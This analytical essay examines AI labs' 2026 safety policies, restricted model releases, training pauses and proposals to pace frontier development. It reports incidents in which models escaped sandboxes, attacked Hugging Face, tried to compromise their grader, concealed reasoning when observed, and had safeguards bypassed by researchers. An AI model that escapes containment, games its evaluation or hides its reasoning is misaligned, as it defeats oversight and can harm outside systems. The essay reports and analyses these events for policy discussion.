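Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

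The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The fuller reason the policy gives is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

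| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
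| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research.

Anthropic gives no figure for a significant lead. If a significant lead means at least two months, and the necessary safety work takes four months, Anthropic has promised to do all of the work when it is six months ahead, about two months of it when it is four months ahead, and none when it is one month ahead. When the lead runs out, the commitment to match careful competitors can apply. Together, the two commitments resemble the pacing pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader slows down while it is ahead and both firms keep to a safe speed once they are level.

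No commitment requires a delay when a close competitor has weaker precautions. Anthropic was probably in this position in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic had met the research threshold by its own forecasts, although it had judged that its newest released model did not meet it. OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the ECI, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else was close. Its promise to match its competitors would have applied only if it had strong evidence about the safety of every one of them.

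Anthropic can still choose to delay in such a case, and writes that it would "strongly consider" it. It has also made it harder to go ahead merely because other developers are dangerous too. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic has to describe how its models and protections compare with competitors'. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold it to its mission, both have to approve the risk report.

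Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Zvi also objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Anthropic presents its recommendations for the industry as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account a company that does less is not doing enough. Anthropic would reply that a pause by one company would not be enough either.

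Both points can be true, but the change has a drawback that Anthropic's argument leaves out. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well. A promise that lapses when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead is much less credible, because outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies.

### Google DeepMind's condition

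Google DeepMind went further in one respect when it wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This wording does not mention who is ahead, so a leader could use it to drop a precaution that a company two years behind had not adopted, and a follower could do the same if the leader had not adopted it. A longer lead would therefore not make the promise any firmer.

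Google DeepMind has revised the framework twice since, in September 2025 and April 2026, so the 2025 sentence may no longer reflect the company's position. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April version as an improvement, particularly on security. It also finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

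### What Mythos Preview could do, and who could use it

Anthropic's staff first had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company published its rewritten policy. The model was built for general use but proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, the company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

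Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes a test in which researchers put an early version of Claude Mythos in a sealed computing environment and asked it to break out and send a message. It got onto the internet and emailed the safety researcher Sam Bowman. It also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic said that the model evaded restrictions very rarely, and less often than earlier models.

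Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted the model to about 50 companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside $100 million in credits for them to use it. The aim was to repair important software before the public, including criminals, could use models of this kind. By June, about 200 organisations had access, according to Digital Applied (2026). Eleven of the first group, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, worked directly with Anthropic, so the restriction shut out ordinary customers but not every competitor.

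None of Anthropic's three commitments required any of this. The commitment for a leader covers only models that pass the research threshold, and as of October Anthropic had not designated any of its models as passing it. Project Glasswing is an example of a leader choosing to hold back, but it is not evidence of whether the company would keep a written promise to do so under less favorable conditions.

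### A broader release, interrupted

In early June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable line with added safeguards because people could otherwise misuse such models for cyberattacks or to create dangerous weapons. Selected partners got Mythos 5, which has the same core but lacks some of the filters.

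Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and show how to exploit them.

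On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also agreed to let the government test future models before release.

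Access to the less restricted versions widened again on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, with the original partners moving to a specialised tier.

### What the delay cost

In October, Amodei listed the restriction among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his reply to a critic: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic has published no estimate of the lost revenue, and as its chief executive, Amodei has an obvious interest in describing the sacrifice as large.

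OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the ECI, went on sale around 9 July. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview from the day of its announcement, it would have had the best model on the market for about three months. Waiting until Fable 5 was ready reduced that to one month. The government's order then took away 19 days, so Anthropic had a model of this class on general sale for only about 11 days before OpenAI did.

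Three months is probably too high an estimate of what Anthropic could have gained. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, was within two ECI points of Mythos Preview, and many customers would not have noticed the difference. Anthropic also kept selling its Opus models, and it charged partners for Mythos Preview once they had used their credits. The price was five times that of Opus 4.7, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

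The restriction did not necessarily reduce Anthropic's lead in unreleased models, because its staff could use Mythos Preview throughout. It also would not have prevented an accident like the sandbox escape, which happened inside the company weeks or months before anyone could have bought the model. Understanding AI raised the possibility that companies would start routinely keeping their best models for internal use. If they did, restricted release would protect the public from one danger but make it harder to see how far ahead the leader was.

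### What competitors did with comparable models

OpenAI copied part of the restriction. In April it was already planning to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* Albergotti and Smith note that a new OpenAI model had a limited release on 26 June, the day the government eased its block on Mythos 5. OpenAI put Sol on general sale about two weeks later, but it subsequently sold GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. Like Anthropic, it ended up offering a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users, though the two companies' practices were not identical.

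Amodei would call this a race to the top, in which a leader's good example spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that such examples influence other companies more when the leader sets them, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI may have had other reasons. By the end of June, it had seen the government force a competitor's most advanced model off the market within days of its launch.

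Chinese developers released the weights of their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, was clearly weaker than the best American models at attacking networks, though it occasionally succeeded. In early October, Anthropic said that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and Z.AI cannot withdraw the copies or add filters to them later.

The six months between April and October are a better measure of what Project Glasswing achieved than the three months before OpenAI caught up, because OpenAI's model came with safeguards and its release did not give criminals the same opportunity. The revenue Anthropic risked by waiting depended mainly on its lead over OpenAI, whereas the time it could give defenders depended on its lead over open-weight developers. If open-weight models had been only two months behind, the same restriction would have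 cost Anthropic about as much and given defenders a third of the time.

Six months was enough time to repair a great deal of software, including Firefox, but not all of it. When Anthropic expanded the project, it said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them. Users also aren't protected by a repair until they install it.

### Was it marketing?

From the start, some observers suspected the warnings were partly advertising. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of saying "most powerful", and whether talk of danger covered up a shortage of chips to serve the model. It also asked who gains when only a few dozen companies, most of them already dominant, can use the best models.

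OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it held back its GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to spread misinformation. The danger turned out to be exaggerated. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and that Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the public case for withholding it.

Anthropic itself gave the sceptics an argument in June, while defending Fable 5 against the government's order. It said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to reveal, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos*. But that is evidence only about the flaws in Amazon's demonstration, not about the most that a Mythos model could do.

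The evidence that the capability was real is strong. Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated takeover of an entire network, although real networks often have more defences. Mythos Preview also scored far above the best open-weight model of June on CAISI's browser-attack test. The evidence also includes a list of confirmed flaws, and GPT-2's critics had nothing comparable to explain away. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day of the announcement. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, added that a false claim would have backfired quickly, because the world's largest technology and security companies could check it.

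A real danger does not rule out a commercial motive. The announcement brought Anthropic much attention, and the company may well have been short of chips in April. But a chip shortage cannot explain why Anthropic still makes security researchers apply for Mythos 5.2 when anyone can buy Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards.

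## The pauses of 2026 and the proposals to slow the frontier

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview delayed sales while the company's internal research continued. Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their training, and both called for rules that would slow every company at the frontier. Each was willing to accept a delay of days or weeks on its own, but anything longer depended on competitors or governments.

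| Date in 2026 | Step | Done alone | Dependent on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff letter | Nothing | Any slowdown |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | Two weeks of some training | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators | Shared standards and limits on the pace |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's second pause | Eleven days of training and evaluation | Nothing |
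| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary audits, no delay | No limit on speed |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Six weeks' delay to one model, and a 14-day wait before new models help with research | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| 30 November | OpenAI's proposal | Publication of its loss record | Limits at shared capability thresholds |

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

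In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their closed test environment. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that roughly 95% of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

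OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to slow automated AI development if necessary. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

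The letter did not yet ask any company to slow down, so the signatories gave nothing up by signing it. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone loses.

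On 18 August, OpenAI announced a unilateral two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the pause in training GPT-6 Astra lasted a little over two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI put Astra on sale in early September even though the testers had told the company that they could not establish whether the model was safe.

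### The September essay, the second pause and the Accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for acting then. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

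The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else.

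Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not endorse any particular policy. Of the three, only Altman made a commitment on behalf of his company, and Anthropic had already taken the same step.

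Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC.

OpenAI unveiled Sol during its second pause. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause therefore covered work on future models, and OpenAI kept launching finished ones.

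The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. According to Amodei, it called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. It sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic first wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It was also holding back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker.

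Critics quickly suggested that Anthropic had missed a deadline and was presenting the delay as restraint. The company had already given its explanation in late October, when it disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. But outsiders cannot tell from a postponed date whether the staff would have been ready on time.

The second essay also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants Congress to impose this rule on every frontier company. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety research.

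A wait sets a company back by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. In a 14-day wait, the company does what would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so it loses 2.3 days. In a 90-day wait, it loses 15 days. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the company would lose about nine days in the shorter wait and 60 in the longer one. The rule therefore delays a company more as AI takes over more of the research, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

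OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, proposes shared capability thresholds instead. A company could cross each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss, and gives this as a reason for publishing its own record. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a problem for any such threshold.

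### Did the pauses change OpenAI's position?

OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure, and nobody outside the company has measured the effect of either pause.

The effect would be hard to detect even with good data. The two pauses lasted just under four weeks in total. A developer gaining 15 ECI points a year gains about one point in that time, or two at twice that speed. Both gains are within the error of a typical score. On OpenAI's loss record, four weeks of progress at the recent pace changes the loss by about 0.01, which is no more than the rounding in figures read from its chart.

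OpenAI was about two ECI points ahead of Anthropic in September and level with it in October and November. The pauses may have contributed to that change, but so may Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 or noise. The models that OpenAI stopped training in September may still be unreleased, in which case any loss of ground would show only when they come out.

Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company started from a tie. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, the six-week delay could leave Anthropic's next model two to three and a half points below where it would otherwise have been on that date. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

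### A year or two of extra time

Amodei's first argument for pacing is that extra time has become useful. When Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do go wrong in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

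This is a judgment, like the AI Futures Project's estimate that a slower and better-regulated takeoff could lower the risk of disaster from 75% to 40%. The delays so far have been much shorter than a year. By Gan's formula, a six-week delay at the start of a takeoff would lower a 75% risk to about 71%, but only if every company waited.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a similar calculation for the waiting period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), assuming that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer control them. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits, which Amodei has made conditional on a law, could reach his year or two. Both totals assume that progress stops completely during each wait. If each new model tripled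 the speed of research, the longer waits would delay the last generation by eight to 12 months, and the 14-day waits would delay it by less than two months.

Häggström objects that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic would probably answer with the argument in its safety policy that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. A company with a three-month lead that adopted the 90-day wait alone would lose between a sixth and two-thirds of that lead, depending on how much the new model helped with research.

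### Setting an example from the front

The other argument is that a leader's behaviour can influence its rivals. Amodei uses recruiting to explain how. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when the company is in the lead, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

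Altman's promise on evaluators, made on the day Amodei published the first essay, is good evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices, but weaker evidence that a company has to lead to be copied, because OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level at the time. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that a company that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one. Anthropic took a harder line after the Accord, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" (quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

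If a company in second place can still set an example, going faster to take the lead makes sense only if the extra influence is worth the extra speed. Zvi doubts that it is, because a company that races towards superintelligence to set an example encourages its rivals to race too, as well as to copy its safety practices. Nobody has measured either effect.

### Would China slow down?

The US government's main objection is that China would keep going. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" in rejecting Amodei's proposal.

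Scott Alexander answered an earlier form of this objection in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. He expected the safety laws then under discussion to add about 1% to the cost of training a model, mostly through complexity, staff and delay, and the next round of laws to add perhaps another 1%. With both rounds in force, an American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one 9.8 times the size. Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, could reduce the compute advantage to about twofold.

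By Alexander's conversion of cost into time, a 2% increase in cost shortens the American lead by three to six days. This answers the objection to audits and disclosure rules, but not the objection to pacing, which takes weeks or months. Anthropic's six-week delay alone is at least seven times as long as the loss Alexander calculates. The measured lead over China is also closer to six or seven months than to one to two years.

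A better defense of pacing is that its supporters want China to slow down too. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* complains that opponents keep answering proposals for a mutual pause as if they were proposals for America to stop alone. Alexander adds that China, being behind, has more to gain from a mutual pause than the United States does. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that export controls can slow China in the meantime.

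Chinese state media saw those controls as the essay's real purpose. The Global Times called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments nevertheless agreed during a state visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit anyone's progress, but news of a serious incident could change how dangerous each side thinks the race is.

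That belief matters a great deal in a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises. Two players compete, and the result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that a prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Cutting the follower's chip supply does not end this pattern, but it ends when the follower sees a catastrophe as more costly. A larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement, so if both governments believe that the winner takes everything, they will find it harder to reach one.

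Even willing governments would need a way to check on each other. Amodei's proposals for China have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement. He takes the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a model. Governments could count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Similarly, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

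Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risk, also thinks the technology for checking on China is missing. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects that after an AI disaster that kills many people, Trump and Xi will negotiate directly with each other.

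Some researchers think chip factories would be easier to monitor than data centres. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, they propose that governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips built to run approved ones. The supply chain has few points to watch, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes the necessary lithography machines and depends on one German supplier for their mirrors. Anyone cheating would have to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years unnoticed. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The proposal would not help with a six-week or 90-day delay, because the chips already in use would have to be replaced first.

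### A cartel for safety?

Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to regulate it. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies because only rich, established ones can afford to comply. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the companies to police themselves, saying they needed neither permission nor a cartel to do so.

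The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Mandatory audits and outside testing cost money, and if small developers had to pay for them, the leaders would benefit. The waiting period would instead help followers catch up. It applies to frontier models that are significantly more capable than before, so a developer some months behind could keep using its newest model for research while the leaders waited.

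American competition law is a more practical obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements between competitors, but they treat a plain agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise by several companies to slow down could fall into this category, and that a safety argument would then probably fail. The law on joint research offers only partial protection. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be much safer legally, but it would not slow development.

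Amodei recognised the antitrust problem and suggested government mediation or waivers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A law that applied to every frontier company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Steps that a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own training, would also avoid it.

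### Who would have to agree

Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to slow down together because neither is far ahead. If both stop for a month, neither falls behind the other. A company with a long lead would have to give up more of its advantage before its rival had any reason to slow down in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a leader prefers to race.

How long the two could wait depends on the nearest company outside the agreement. The table uses the most recent estimates, from September and October, of each company's distance from the frontier.

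| Companies that slow down | Nearest company outside | Room for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | About 1 month |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta | About 3 months |
| All leading US companies | Chinese developers | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates come from different scales and leave out unreleased models, and xAI's position is too uncertain to include. But the differences are large enough to matter. Hassabis sounded willing and Zuckerberg did not, so a voluntary agreement might last about three months before Meta caught up. A law that also covered Meta would roughly double that time. Alberto thinks the American companies are far enough ahead of China that pacing would not endanger their position. That is plausible for a delay of two or three months but doubtful for a year.

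Close competitors also have more to gain by cheating, as Askell and colleagues noted. If two companies are level and both promise to wait 90 days, one that secretly starts after 30 could gain a clear lead. Each would want to know that the other was keeping its promise.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. The evaluators would report incidents, check that a company follows its own safety practices, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Embedding them requires no agreement between competitors, so it raises no antitrust problem.

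Waiting periods would be far easier to enforce than limits on the rate of progress, which is a good reason to prefer them. An evaluator who can see training schedules and records of computer use can establish whether a training run has started, or whether researchers used a new model before its 14-day waiting period ended. By contrast, METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so it could not have shown that the company was breaking a hypothetical legal limit of 1.5.

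In November, OpenAI described the problem of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Evaluators could also help with this problem. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had kept a promise, without sharing either company's methods.

Zvi finds that the companies have so far not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have intellectual property to protect. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot punish anyone, and a company that lets it in voluntarily can presumably ask it to leave.

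Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative notes that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and alleges that METR has financial and personal ties to Anthropic through one of METR's funders. METR takes no money from AI companies. An evaluator that a regulator chose and paid would be less open to this suspicion, and the government could act on its findings.

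### Is pacing enough?

Some critics object that pacing does not stop the race. Häggström compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading the second essay.

The alternative is for a company to stop by itself and warn the public. Alexander named this strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", when he argued against it in the autumn of 2026. Zvi summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause would be best but probably will not happen. Without one, the best remaining hope is that careful companies are ahead and use their lead for safety, which they cannot do if they have already stopped. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the technology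 company Mechanize, that companies can take costly precautions only if they have a lead over at least the trailing firms, which would catch up during a pause and take more risks.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is uncomfortable with building a lead now to use it to slow down later. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argues that in practice this is the same as trying to dominate the technology, since in both cases a group that considers itself the good side accelerates as fast as it can. The plan also depends on the leader slowing down later, which Anthropic's safety policy promises only in vague terms.

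In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks both sides overlook a middle course. A leading company would announce that it had stopped capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody did, it would resume. It would lose at most the time it spent paused, and it would learn whether its rivals were willing to stop. Irving also thinks a company would find this easier than promising to stop if others do, because it could define the pause to suit its own teams and would not have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped. OpenAI's September pause did not test the idea, because OpenAI stopped to do safety and security work and resumed after eleven days.
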